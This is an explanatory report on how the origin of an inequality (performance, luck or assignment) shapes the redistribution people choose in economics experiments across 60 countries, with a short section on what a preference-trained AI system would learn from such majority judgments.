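# How the origin of inequality shapes the redistribution a majority wants from AI

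## What is the origin of an inequality, and what would it mean for an AI to follow the majority?

Redistribution moves money or other resources between people, usually to narrow a gap between them. How much redistribution people want depends on the size of the gap and on its origin, meaning what caused one person to have more than another before any redistribution. *Fairness Across the World*, an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, found that the origin of an inequality had a substantially larger effect on how much inequality people accepted than the cost of redistribution did. Developers train many AI systems on human choices, ratings or votes, so a system that learns to divide resources in this way learns from judgments that depend on the origin of the inequality.

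### One gap, three origins

Two people do the same small job online. One is due to get 6 dollars and the other nothing. Before the money goes out, a third person hears about the split and can change it.

The two workers could end up with the same unequal amounts in three ways. The 6 dollars could go to whoever did the job better. A lottery could pick the winner, regardless of the quality of the work. Or the organiser could put one worker in a role labelled "high" and the other in a role labelled "low" before the job began, with the 6 dollars attached to the high role.

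Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, ran the performance and lottery versions with real money. They hired 1,334 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and recruited about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway to decide on the splits. Each decision-maker saw one pair of workers and one origin, and could choose any whole-dollar division from 6–0 to 0–6. The "high" role is a simplified form of a common setup in economic games, in which the experimenter gives players unequal endowments (starting money) before they play.

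In this report, effort is how hard a person tries, and performance is what the person produces, such as the number of tasks completed. Luck is a chance event, such as a lottery, that decides who gets more. Assignment is a starting position that an experimenter, institution or system gives a person before anyone acts, either at random or by a rule.

Assignment and luck overlap when the organiser fills the high role by tossing a coin, because chance then decides who gets it, as in a lottery. But an organiser can also use a rule, such as seniority or a test score, and then it matters what the rule measures. People who hold a position may also come to see it as theirs. Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022) asked subjects to redistribute unequal, unearned endowments between two anonymous recipients. Subjects redistributed nearly everything needed to equalise the endowments when the recipients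 did not know their starting amounts, and 20 percent less when the recipients knew them. In the main experiment of Almås and colleagues, the workers never learned who had won the lottery, and the decision-makers knew this. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of attitudes to luck, but perhaps a poor guide to how people treat a windfall that someone is already counting on.

The distinction between effort and performance causes more trouble, because many experiments that claim to study reward for effort study reward for performance. They do this because an experimenter can count completed tasks but cannot see how hard anyone tried. In the "merit" version of the American–Norwegian experiment, the worker who did better at a code-recognition task took the whole 6 dollars, however narrow the lead. That worker may have tried harder or may just have had quicker eyes.

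Drucker (2025), in *Difficult Merits*, illustrates the problem with two students doing homework, one in a quiet room and the other in a corner with siblings running around. The same hour of effort produces different amounts of finished work. Differences in talent have a similar effect. To separate these factors, Drucker had participants turn letters into numbers with a key. In one experiment, some participants got two-letter tasks and others got three- or four-letter ones, so difficulty varied for reasons outside the worker's control. In another, everyone got three-letter tasks, and Drucker measured individual productivity by timing each person on ten of them before the paid work began. This measure reflects typing speed and short-term memory, but also willingness to hurry. Since effort can't be measured separately, "earned inequality" will mean inequality that follows differences in performance,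 whether they come from effort or ability.

### What counts as fair

Economists who run these experiments usually sort people's answers into three fairness views. An egalitarian wants equal shares whatever the origin of the inequality. A meritocrat accepts earned inequality as fair but wants to remove inequality due to luck. A libertarian, as these economists use the term, accepts inequality from either performance or luck. In the case of the two workers, each would choose as follows.

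| View | The better worker got the 6 dollars | The lottery winner got them | The "high" role got them, filled at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egalitarian | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Meritocratic | More for the better worker, up to 6–0 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Libertarian | 6–0 | 6–0 | 6–0 |

Only the meritocrat's row changes from left to right. So if a population with these views accepts more inequality in the performance version than in the lottery version, its meritocrats must account for the whole difference.

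The views also have exact forms. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, consider two people who each produce an amount *a* and sell it at a price *p* that they do not control. Their joint earnings are *X*. The fair income for person 1 is then:

- egalitarian: *X* / 2
- meritocratic: *X* × *a*₁ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)
- libertarian: *X* × *a*₁*p*₁ / (*a*₁*p*₁ + *a*₂*p*₂), which is just what person 1 earned.

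Suppose one worker completes 40 tasks at 10 cents each and another completes 20 at 40 cents each, with the rates set by chance. They earn 4 and 8 dollars, for a total of 12. An egalitarian would give each worker 6 dollars, and a libertarian would leave their earnings unchanged. A meritocrat would divide the money by tasks completed, giving the first worker 8 dollars and the second 4, which reverses their ranking. Meritocracy can therefore require more redistribution than equality does, though it can look like a compromise between equality and no redistribution when the only choice is how much of a single prize to move.

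Almås and colleagues label people who leave a lottery result in place "libertarian", but the term fits them only loosely. In *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, Fehr and Wu define libertarianism as the ideal that outcomes are fair if they come from voluntary exchange and respect for property rights. Someone who holds that ideal might well question the organiser's right to fill the "high" role. Almås and colleagues concede that their definition amounts to finding the status quo fair, and argue that this comes close to the libertarian position on redistribution in society.

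These labels describe groups better than individuals. Each decision-maker in the American–Norwegian experiment saw only one version, so no individual's choices could show that they treated the two origins differently. The researchers instead inferred the share of each type from the group's choices. They counted people who split equally in the performance version as egalitarians and people who gave everything to the lottery winner as libertarians. The share of meritocrats is the share who favoured the better worker minus the share who favoured the lucky one.

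### Spectators and stakeholders

The third person in the case is a spectator, someone who decides how to divide money between others and has no stake in the result. If one of the two workers decided instead, that worker would be a stakeholder, because their own payoff would depend on the division.

Researchers like spectators because a spectator's choice is easy to read. With nothing to gain, and no cost to moving the money, a spectator can be expected to pick the division that seems fair. A stakeholder's choice mixes fairness with self-interest. In the model that Almås and colleagues use in their 2022 review, a stakeholder values income *y* but dislikes straying from the fair amount *m*, with a weight *β* on fairness:

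*V* = *y* − *β*(*y* − *m*)² / 2*X*

The stakeholder's best choice is *y* = *m* + *X*/*β*, up to the whole of *X*. They take the amount they think is fair, plus an extra amount that shrinks as they care more about fairness. Suppose the better worker decides the split and keeps 5 of the 6 dollars. We cannot tell from this choice alone whether the worker is an egalitarian who thinks 3 is fair and has a *β* of 3, or a meritocrat who thinks 4 is fair and has a *β* of 6.

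One way around this is to test a case where all the views agree. In an experiment with Norwegian 15-year-olds, described in the same review, both members of each pair had earned 50 kroner. Every view therefore called for an even split, and participants who kept more than half were acting out of self-interest. But this method works only when there is no inequality to judge. Fehr and Wu list the general problem among those the field has not resolved. When stakeholders depart from a fairness ideal, they may care less about it, have switched to a different ideal, or be responding to strategic incentives. Voters in real elections are mostly stakeholders, so the same problem arises for a system that learns from votes.

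### How a system learns from preferences

A preference-trained system is an AI system whose behaviour developers have fitted to human choices, ratings or votes. Developers usually start by collecting many comparisons. In each one, a person sees a case and two possible responses to it, such as a 3–3 split and a 4–2 split, and picks the better one.

They then fit a model that predicts the choices. The model gives every option a score, *r*, and the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one option to the other. A common form is

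P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When the scores are equal, A wins half the time. When A's score is 1 higher, A wins about 73 percent of the time, and when it is 2 higher, about 88 percent. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Last, the developers optimise a policy against the model. A policy is the rule by which the system turns a case into an action, here a division of money. The developers adjust the policy until its actions score highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. The scores are the model's predictions of what people would prefer, so the developers can optimise the policy on cases that no person has judged.

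Winning a majority vote is only one of at least three aims a developer might have for such a system. Another is to maximise average approval, which also counts how strongly people feel or how far down their list an option falls. A third is to satisfy a written principle, whatever people say about the particular case. These aims can give different answers to the same problem.

Suppose 100 people consider three splits, 3–3, 4–2 and 5–1, in the version where the better worker got the money. Of these, 51 like 3–3 best, then 4–2, then 5–1. The other 49 like 4–2 best, then 5–1, then 3–3. In a vote, 3–3 beats each of the other splits by 51 to 49. A crude measure of average approval gives a split two points for each first place and one for each second. On that measure, 4–2 gets 149 points, against 102 for 3–3 and 49 for 5–1. If the principle is payment in proportion to output, and the workers completed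 50 tasks and 10, the answer is 5–1, even though all 100 people prefer 4–2 to 5–1.

The training method just described would pick 4–2 here. If people compare every pair of splits equally often and the model gives each split a single score, the scores rank the splits by how many comparisons they win in total. The fitted model would predict that about 67 people in 100 prefer 4–2 to 3–3, when only 49 do. With two options, the method picks the one the majority prefers, but with three or more it may not. A developer who wants the majority's choice can train for it directly by having people vote between the system's rule and rival rules and rewarding the system for votes won, as researchers have done with an AI that redistributed money among players in a game.

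The split a majority prefers can change with the origin of the inequality, even if nobody's principles change. Suppose 100 spectators choose between a 3–3 and a 4–2 split, and 30 are egalitarians, 30 are libertarians and 40 are meritocrats. (These figures are invented, but Almås and colleagues put the meritocratic share at 37.5 percent in the United States and 42.5 percent in Norway.) If the better worker got the money, the meritocrats side with the libertarians and 4–2 wins by 70 to 30. If a lottery decided who got it, they side with the egalitarians and 3–3 wins by the same margin.

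A system's fairness target is the standard of fair division it has in effect learned to satisfy. If the majority's choice changes with the origin of an inequality, a system trained on that majority could have learned the meritocrats' own rule, which gives different answers for different origins. It could also have learned one fixed answer that happened to suit the origin in the training cases, which it would go on applying where the origin is different. The two may be impossible to tell apart on the training cases alone.

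## How much does the origin change the inequality people accept?

People in 60 countries accepted almost twice as much inequality when the better worker had won the money as when a lottery had picked the winner. The estimate comes from *Fairness Across the World* by Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, released as a working paper in March 2025 and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. Its design comes from the earlier American–Norwegian experiment.

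### The United States and Norway

The American–Norwegian experiment had a third version besides the performance and lottery ones. A lottery again picked the winner, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar that reached the other worker. A spectator could keep the 6–0 split or change it to 4–1, 2–2 or 0–3. Each spectator saw one of the three versions, chosen at random.

Almås and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure the inequality each spectator left. For two people with incomes *x* and *y*, they calculated it as |*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*), so a 6–0 split has a Gini of 1, 5–1 has 0.67, 4–2 has 0.33 and 3–3 has 0. The average Ginis were as follows.

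| Version | United States | Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Performance | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Lottery, with a cost of redistribution | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every version, but the origin of the inequality changed how much both groups accepted by a similar amount, 0.20 in the United States and 0.16 in Norway. The cost of redistribution had very little effect, indistinguishable from zero in the United States and borderline significant in Norway.

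People split sharply around these averages. In the lottery version 53.5 percent of Americans equalised completely, compared with only 15.3 percent in the performance version. The Norwegian shares were 78.4 and 35.6 percent. So in both countries a majority equalised when the prize came from a lottery, but only a minority did when it came from performance, much like the invented electorate of 100 spectators in the previous section. Even when equalising meant destroying a third of the money, 58.1 percent of Americans and 76.0 percent of Norwegians chose 2–2.

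Across all three versions, the average Gini was 0.43 in the United States and 0.24 in Norway. Almås and colleagues find this gap strikingly similar to the real gap in income inequality between the two countries. The similarity is probably a coincidence of scale, because the ordinary Gini formula, which cannot exceed 0.5 for two people, would make the experimental gap half as large.

A follow-up with 1,340 new spectators tested whether people treat a lottery windfall differently once the winner knows about it. Half the pairs of workers learned who had won. The spectators knew this and chose almost exactly as before. Charité and colleagues, however, saw less redistribution when recipients knew their starting amounts, so a recipient's knowledge seems to matter only in some settings.

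### Reading fairness views from single choices

Each spectator judged only one version, so the shares of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians come from comparing groups. Among Americans who judged the performance version, 15.3 percent split equally and count as egalitarians. Nearly everyone else, about 85 percent, gave more to the better worker. In the lottery version, about 46 percent gave more to the winner. Spectators were assigned to a version at random, so the two groups should be alike on average, and about 46 percent of the performance group would also have favoured a lucky winner. That leaves about 38 percent who favoured the better worker because of the performance, and they count as meritocrats. The published figure, 37.5 percent, is also adjusted for the few spectators who gave more to the worker who had started with nothing.

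Libertarians are the 29.4 percent who let the lottery winner keep all 6 dollars. The three shares add up to about 82 percent, and Almås and colleagues label the remaining 18 percent "other". About 46 percent favoured the lottery winner and 29 percent gave the winner everything, so about 17 percent let the winner keep more than half the money but not all of it. These people make up most of the "other" group, because dividing a lottery prize 4–2 fits none of the three views.

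The method needs some assumptions about choices that nobody observed:

- Someone who splits a performance prize equally would also split a lottery prize equally.
- Someone who favours the better worker would not give a lottery winner less than half.
- Someone who lets a lottery winner keep everything would let the better worker keep everything too.
- Seeing one version and not the other does not change a person's fairness view.

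The third looks the most fragile. Spectators knew which worker had done better but not by how much. A person might think that a lottery result should stand because those were the rules, but that a worker who may have won by a single task deserves 4 dollars rather than 6. This person would look like a libertarian in the lottery version and a meritocrat in the performance version. If there are many such people, the comparison still shows how far the origin shifts a population's choices, but the shares no longer measure how many people are of each type.

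### Sixty countries

For the larger study, the researchers added their experiment to the 2018 Gallup World Poll, an international survey. About 65,800 people took part, including at least 1,000 in each country and more than 3,600 in China, according to slides from a 2020 draft of *Fairness Across the World*. The 60 countries hold about 80 percent of the world's population. Each spectator made a decision about a real pair of workers. All the workers came from one online marketplace. The researchers adjusted the 6 dollars for local prices. In the study's preregistration, they planned for about 20,000 spectators in each version.

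The menu was shorter than in the American–Norwegian experiment. Spectators could leave the money alone, move some of it or equalise.

| Choice | Lottery or performance | Lottery, with a cost | Gini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it | 6–0 | 6–0 | 1 |
| Redistribute some | 4.50–1.50 | 3.60–1.20 | 0.5 |
| Equalise | 3–3 | 2–2 | 0 |

When redistribution has a cost, half of what the winner gives up is lost. Choosing 3.60–1.20, for example, takes 2.40 from the winner and gives 1.20 to the other worker. Each row has the same Gini with and without the cost, so any change in the average Gini must come from people choosing differently.

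*A global geography of justice*, an account of the working paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives an average Gini of 0.366 in the lottery version, 0.678 in the performance version and 0.417 with the cost. Compared with the lottery version, performance raised accepted inequality by 85 percent and the cost raised it by 14 percent. In the 2020 draft, the cost raised the Gini by almost the same amount, 0.050, but performance raised it by 0.259 instead of 0.312. In both sets of figures, the origin had at least five times the effect of the cost.

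The newspaper also reports that about 50 percent of people worldwide are meritocrats, about 30 percent egalitarians and just under 20 percent libertarians. These shares can't be right if the averages are right and the researchers inferred the shares as they did before. Each spectator's Gini is at most 1, so an average of 0.366 in the lottery version means that at least 36.6 percent of spectators left some inequality. If 30 percent are egalitarians, at most 70 percent favoured the better worker in the performance version. The share of meritocrats is the difference between these two percentages, so it is at most about 33 percent. The averages are consistent with each other and the cost effect matches the draft, so the shares are more doubtful. They may be based on another definition, or the newspaper may have rounded or misread them.

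### Where people accept luck

Countries differ mostly in how much inequality they accept when a lottery causes it. In the 2020 draft, Norwegians left the least inequality in the lottery version, followed by Canadians and the Dutch. The Chinese left the most, followed by the Vietnamese and Indians. Americans were near the middle, leaving the 28th-least inequality, but they left the fourth-most in the performance version. On this evidence, Americans stand out much more for accepting earned inequality than for accepting inequality due to luck.

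China and India had the two smallest differences between the versions, but for different reasons. Chinese spectators left a lot of inequality in both versions, and the third most of any country in the performance version. Indian spectators left about an average amount in the performance version but an unusually large amount in the lottery version.

People in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted less inequality from luck than people elsewhere did, and more inequality from performance. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its income per person. They don't claim to know why. Meritocratic institutions may make countries richer, or people living under them may come to see them as fair.

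Accounts of the Chinese result conflict. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 35 to 40 percent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality from luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the journal article, reports that a majority in China and India opposes redistributing gains from chance. The press release is more plausible. If only 40 percent of Chinese spectators had left any inequality in the lottery version, their average Gini could not have exceeded 0.40, which is barely above the world average, yet China ranked first of the 60 countries.

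Cornelius Cappelen, a researcher on a separate survey of China, told Science Norway that as many as 20 percent of Chinese people could count as libertarians. But that survey used the word for people who think the government should not redistribute income at all, which is a different test from leaving a lottery prize alone.

In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Tungodden says the researchers can only speculate about why people in China let the winner keep the prize. One possibility is that "luck" means different things in different cultures. Tungodden says that in some cultures, nothing happens by chance and every event has a meaning. A spectator who thinks this way may not regard a lottery winner as merely lucky.

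Upbringing may also help explain the difference between the countries. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes a follow-up in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to redistribute a reward between two children who had done the same task. The Norwegians were much more inclined to equalise. Tungodden adds that the Chinese participants accepted inequality due to luck almost as often between five-year-olds as between adults, while Norwegians' acceptance of it between children was about zero. The difference between the countries therefore doesn't depend on the idea that adults should bear the consequences of a gamble.

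The experiment may also measure reluctance to interfere rather than views on fairness. A libertarian would leave 6–0 in place, but so would someone who would rather not interfere. The three-option menu cannot distinguish the two, because it offers no way to decline to decide without leaving the winner with everything. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, ran a redistribution experiment in China and France to separate these explanations. If reluctance to choose accounts for much of the Chinese result, the method overstates the number of libertarians in China and understates the number of meritocrats.

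If an AI system learns from votes, the voters' country would matter a good deal when inequality comes from luck. The system could learn opposite rules for the same lottery prize from Norwegian and Chinese voters.

### What people believe about their own country

In the experiment, the researchers told people where the inequality came from. Outside the experiment, people have to rely on their beliefs about its causes, so the World Poll also included questions about those beliefs. Respondents rated how much they agreed that luck is a main cause of the gap between rich and poor in their country, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also rated statements about hard work, inborn ability, family opportunities, selfishness, crime, patience and willingness to take risks.

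Family opportunities ranked first among the explanations for inequality, ahead of luck, both inside and outside the OECD. Hard work and ability ranked last. Average agreement with both was slightly below the neutral point of 3, and the most common answer was "strongly disagree", compared with "strongly agree" for luck. The working paper sums this up as a worldwide belief that luck plays a greater role than merit in shaping inequality.

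A meritocrat, who thinks performance justifies a gap, can still support a great deal of redistribution if they believe the rich owe their wealth mostly to well-placed parents. In the 2020 draft, people's choices in the experiment did not correlate with their beliefs about the sources of inequality, but the choices and the beliefs each separately predicted whether people wanted redistribution.

Support for redistribution was high, averaging 4.19 out of 5 when people were asked whether their government should aim to reduce the differences between rich and poor. Support was clearly higher in countries where more people called the inequality unfair, but not clearly higher in countries with more inequality.

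### Business students, and four samples of Americans

National averages hide differences within countries. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025; latest version June 2026) studied 271 MBA students at Cornell University. They chose this group because they expected such students to have unusual influence over pay and policy later. The students made all three kinds of decision in random order and could move the 6 dollars in steps of 50 cents. The main analysis uses each student's first decision, to match the earlier experiments.

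The students left an average Gini of 0.43 after a coin flip and 0.61 when the better worker had won. Redistribution again cost half of the money moved, and this cost raised the Gini by 0.21. Among Americans in the American–Norwegian experiment, it raised the Gini by 0.01. The cost mattered about as much as the origin for these students. Cornell business undergraduates responded to the cost in nearly the same way.

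Preuss and colleagues compare the students with four samples of the American public. The first comes from the American–Norwegian experiment, the second from Cohn and colleagues, who also studied wealthy people, and the third from the Survey of Consumer Expectations. Harrs and Sterba recruited the fourth on the online platform Prolific. The fairness views are given as percentages.

| Sample | People | Gini, luck | Gini, performance | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | Other |
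| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American–Norwegian experiment | 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 15 | 38 | 29 | 18 |
| Cohn and colleagues | 614 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 17 | 60 | 13 | 9 |
| Consumer survey | 197 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 9 | 37 | 40 | 15 |
| Prolific | 1,476 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 15 | 45 | 9 | 31 |
| Cornell MBA students | 271 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 10 | 23 | 23 | 44 |

The four public samples together have a Gini of 0.29 for luck and 0.57 for performance, both below the students' figures. But the students left less inequality than the consumer survey's respondents, whether it came from luck or performance, and for luck they differ significantly from only two of the four samples. The students' response to the cost is more distinctive, though only one of the public samples was tested for it. Americans in that sample with household incomes above $100,000 also responded, by 0.17. It is unclear whether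 business school teaches people to care about such costs or attracts people who already do.

The American estimates in the table also vary too much to rely on any one of them. The libertarian share ranges from 9 to 40 percent. The Gini for luck varies by 0.30 between American samples, more than the 0.20 difference between the United States and Norway. The experiments differed in recruitment, stakes and menus, and the consumer survey was small. Still, people in every sample accepted more inequality from performance than from luck.

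The students have the largest share in the "other" column, at 44 percent. Because each student made several decisions, Preuss and colleagues could identify some of the patterns in this group. About a fifth of all students were what they call "moderates", who rewarded performance more than luck but still let the lucky worker keep an advantage, for instance by leaving 6–0 after a performance win and 4–2 after a coin flip. A larger group of unclassified students followed no common pattern, and some of them chose the same in-between split whether performance or luck had decided the winner.

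The repeated decisions also test whether a single choice is enough to infer someone's views. With all decisions included, the shares were 7 percent egalitarian, 29 percent meritocratic, 15 percent libertarian and 49 percent other. Preuss and colleagues found no significant difference from the single-choice shares, but with 271 students this is weak evidence that the two methods agree, especially since the libertarian share fell from 23 to 15 percent.

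The median, the choice of the person in the middle, is more useful than the average for predicting a majority vote. Across the four public samples, the average Gini for luck was 0.30 but the median was only 0.05, so the middle American equalised a lottery prize almost completely. For performance, the average was 0.59 and the median was 0.54. (These are simple averages over the samples, so they differ slightly from the pooled figures.) The origin therefore changes the median by about 0.5, compared with about 0.3 for the average.

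### From a 6-dollar bonus to a tax

There is some evidence that people's choices about splitting a small bonus between strangers reflect their views on taxes. In the United States and Norway, Almås and colleagues asked spectators to rate, on a ten-point scale, whether society should equalise incomes. Each point further against equalising went with a Gini about 0.02 higher in the experiment. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 0.19, roughly the effect of changing the origin of the inequality. Harrs and Sterba used similar games in the United States and five European countries, and found large differences in support for taxes and transfers between people who acted as egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians. Beliefs about merit predicted policy support strongly among meritocrats and less well among others, as the theory implies.

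The small sum may not be a serious problem either. Hufe and Weishaar (2025) found in *Just Cheap Talk?* that high stakes did not significantly change measured fairness preferences. They also found that most people's views fall between strict egalitarianism and strict libertarianism, which suggests that the moderates at Cornell are not unusual.

But people's choices about a bonus can differ a lot from their views on policy. A majority of Americans equalised the lottery prize, yet the most common American answer on the ten-point scale was complete agreement that society should not equalise incomes. These results are consistent if those people think real incomes mostly follow performance, or if they trust themselves to move 3 dollars but don't trust a government to move billions. The experiment excludes both considerations by design. It also leaves out need, because spectators knew nothing about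 the workers' savings, health or families.

The cost of redistribution in the experiment is a leak, meaning that some money vanishes on its way from one worker to the other. The workers had already finished, and in the American–Norwegian version nobody had announced the pay in advance, so redistribution could not make anyone work less. Economists who worry about high taxes worry largely that people will work and invest less. The weak response to the leak shows that most spectators would waste some money to undo bad luck, but not how much lost output they would accept.

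A tax usually cannot treat inequality from luck differently from inequality from performance. Almås and colleagues point out in their review that a progressive income tax takes the same amount from two people with the same high income, however they got it. A voter who would equalise every lottery prize and leave every performance prize alone must choose one tax rate for both, and so has to guess how much of the inequality around them came from luck.

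## What do people count as earned, and what do they do when they cannot tell?

Outside experiments, hardly any inequality comes purely from performance or purely from a lottery. A surgeon's income reflects years of work, but also steady hands, a good school and perhaps parents who could pay for it. In experiments that mix such causes, people accept gaps that come from talent, from narrow wins and from a friend's work. They compensate for some unequal opportunities and ignore others, so their choices don't follow a simple rule such as "undo whatever the person could not control". When they don't know what caused a gap, many move towards an equal split, mostly when they cannot see how much each person produced.

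### Talent and narrow wins

Although nobody chooses their talents, Americans and Norwegians in one survey rated talent closer to hard work than to luck as a fair basis for income. Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2021), in *A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour*, asked about 2,000 people in the two countries how fair it is for various factors to determine a person's income, from 0 (completely unfair) to 10 (completely fair). Hard work averaged 8.4, talent 6.4 and luck 3.2.

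In *The talent paradox*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tested whether people accept more inequality from talent than from luck because they think talent is partly within a person's control. In a large survey of the US population, people accepted more inequality from talent even after the researchers allowed for such beliefs. A follow-up experiment suggests that people care whether someone has acted on a talent. According to NHH's *The Talent Paradox* (2026), a notice from the Norwegian School of Economics about the published article, people may see others as owning what their talent produces once they have used it, even if the talent was beyond their control. It made no difference whether the talent came from a personal or an impersonal characteristic.

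Contests raise a similar problem, because a tiny difference in performance can produce a huge difference in pay. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026) summarises experiments in which Bartling and four colleagues showed spectators the performance and earnings of a winner and a runner-up. More than 7,000 Americans took part. About a third of the spectators redistributed nothing, and winners ended up with about two-thirds of the total on average. Spectators accepted more inequality when it came from performance than when it came from luck, even if the winner led by the smallest possible margin, and a bigger lead made them accept only slightly more.

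This result fits poorly with the proportional rule that economists often attribute to meritocrats. Under that rule, someone who beats a rival by 21 tasks to 20 should get only $3.07 of a $6 prize. Yet when workers earn money by the task, many spectators do divide it in proportion to the tasks completed. What people count as earned therefore seems to depend partly on the terms of the work, such as whether it pays a prize for winning or a rate for each task.

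### Risks people chose to take

A gamble involves both choice and luck. Suppose two people each turn down a sure 3 dollars for a 50% chance of 6 dollars. One wins and the other gets nothing. They made the same choice, so only luck explains why one has more. A third person, who took the sure 3 dollars, made a different choice from both of them.

In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden had participants choose between safe and risky payments, then studied how people divided each pair's earnings. Many participants considered only whether the two people had started with the same opportunities, and did not redistribute based on the results. But most favoured some redistribution afterwards, and many treated gaps between lucky and unlucky gamblers differently from gaps between people who had made different choices.

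Even a choice without a real alternative can make a result look more deserved. *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2023) cites an experiment in which spectators accepted more inequality when workers had chosen between identical alternatives than when they had made no choice. Spectators also accepted more when workers could have avoided a lottery, but only at an unreasonable cost. By most accounts of responsibility, neither group of workers chose to run a risk.

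### Money that a friend earned

When people receive money that someone else worked for, a meritocrat has reasons both for and against letting them receive unequal amounts. The person who worked harder deserves more to pass on, but the recipients did nothing to deserve different amounts.

Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, created this conflict with 43 workers from a German university's subject pool, who moved sliders on a screen. The money went either to the workers themselves or to a real-life friend each worker had named. Each pair of recipients shared 10 dollars, initially split either according to the number of tasks the two workers had chosen to complete or by a random draw. A sample of 543 American spectators judged all four combinations.

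Spectators removed about 80 percent of the inequality when the split was random, about 5 percent when it reflected the recipients' own effort, and 8 percent when it reflected their friends' effort. The difference between 5 and 8 percent is statistically significant but much smaller than the gap between either figure and 80 percent.

Freyer and Guenther model a meritocrat's choice as a weighted average. If *w* is the weight on fairness towards the workers, and the harder worker did a share *e* of the tasks, that worker's friend should get

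*we* + (1 − *w*) / 2

The second term is half the money times the weight on fairness towards the friends. Since the initial split already followed the tasks, a meritocrat removes a fraction 1 − *w* of the inequality. Removing 8 percent therefore implies a weight of about 0.92 on the workers. Allowing for the 21 percent of spectators who were libertarians and the 3 percent who were egalitarians barely changes this.

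Many spectators who noticed the conflict wrote that neither friend was entitled to anything, which left only the workers' claims to consider. Spectators also moved less money if they believed workers wanted their own friends to get more. Freyer and Guenther report that two earlier studies, in which the worker and the recipient were strangers, produced results close to those for luck. People may accept a gift to a friend because they respect the worker's wish to make it, whereas a worker has little reason to favour one stranger over another.

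The experiment complicates the previous section's argument that meritocrats will favour redistribution if they believe the rich owe their wealth to well-placed parents. Some of those meritocrats may first want to know whether the parents earned it. However, the experiment did not test attitudes to inheritance, which involves much larger sums and parents who decide how to divide them.

### Unequal chances to perform

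Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, kept the 6-dollar prize of the American–Norwegian experiment but tested workers on material they had read. In one version, chance decided which worker's reading material lacked several of the answers. In another, both workers read the full material, but one could attempt only 4 of the 15 questions. The spectators knew about these differences but the workers didn't, so both workers had the same reason to try. Each of the four versions below had 210 spectators from a roughly representative American sample.

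| Origin of the 6–0 split | Average share moved to the other worker | Spectators who equalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery | 42.1% | 70.5% |
| Performance, with unequal reading material | 34.1% | 46.7% |
| Performance, with unequal numbers of questions | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Performance, on equal terms | 22.2% | 11.4% |

On this scale, worse reading material moved spectators about 60 percent of the way from performance to luck, and fewer questions moved them about a third of the way. This order is odd because spectators who wanted to make up for a lost chance should have moved more money to the worker with 4 questions. That worker had almost no chance of winning, since only one of the 70 advantaged workers got 4 or fewer right. A worker with the worse material had a better chance, because 11 of the 70 advantaged workers scored no higher than the best disadvantaged worker.

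Dong and colleagues suggest that spectators held the smaller amount of work against the worker who did it, even though that worker could not have done more. The finding on talent was similar, in that people also seemed to reward what someone had actually done. The evidence on task difficulty is also mixed. In the letter-coding experiment described earlier, Drucker found that a significant share of participants, both spectators and stakeholders, compensated people who had harder tasks.

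### Shallow meritocracy

Other disadvantages give people less reason to try, so their effort itself reflects their circumstances. Someone who expects a racist boss to refuse them a promotion may sensibly decide not to work for it. Andre designed an experiment to test whether spectators take this into account.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked up email addresses and could stop whenever they liked. A lottery set each worker's pay at 50 or 10 cents per address. Workers paid 50 cents completed 16.8 tasks on average, and those paid 10 cents completed 5.0. Andre then asked 653 American spectators to divide the joint earnings of pairs made up of one worker on the high rate and one on the low rate. Each spectator judged seven hypothetical divisions of the work, ranging from one worker completing 50 tasks and the other none to the reverse, and one real division, without knowing which was real.

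One group of spectators learned that the workers had found out their pay rates only after they finished. Those workers had faced the same odds while working, so a difference in how many tasks they completed reflected a difference in willingness to work. The other group learned that the workers had known their rates from the start, which had encouraged the high-paid worker and discouraged the low-paid one. Both groups saw the same numbers of completed tasks. A spectator who wanted to correct for discouragement would give the low-paid worker more if the workers had known their rates.

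Spectators made no allowance for the effect of pay rates on effort. They gave the low-paid worker 43.6 percent of the money on average if the workers had known their rates and 44.1 percent if they hadn't. Without redistribution, the low-paid worker would have received 31.9 percent, so spectators did make up for much of the difference in pay per task. The estimate is precise enough to rule out extra compensation of more than 0.8 percentage points when workers had known their rates. When Andre combined this experiment with two variations on it, covering 2,409 people, the effect of workers knowing their rates was 0.0, with a margin of 0.7 points either way.

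Spectators guessed that workers would complete 3.46 times as many tasks at the high rate, close to the true figure of 3.33, so ignorance does not explain the result. Andre had another 274 spectators read about the effect of the rates, including comments from discouraged workers, just before deciding. These spectators gave the low-paid worker 43.5 percent, so inattention does not explain the result either.

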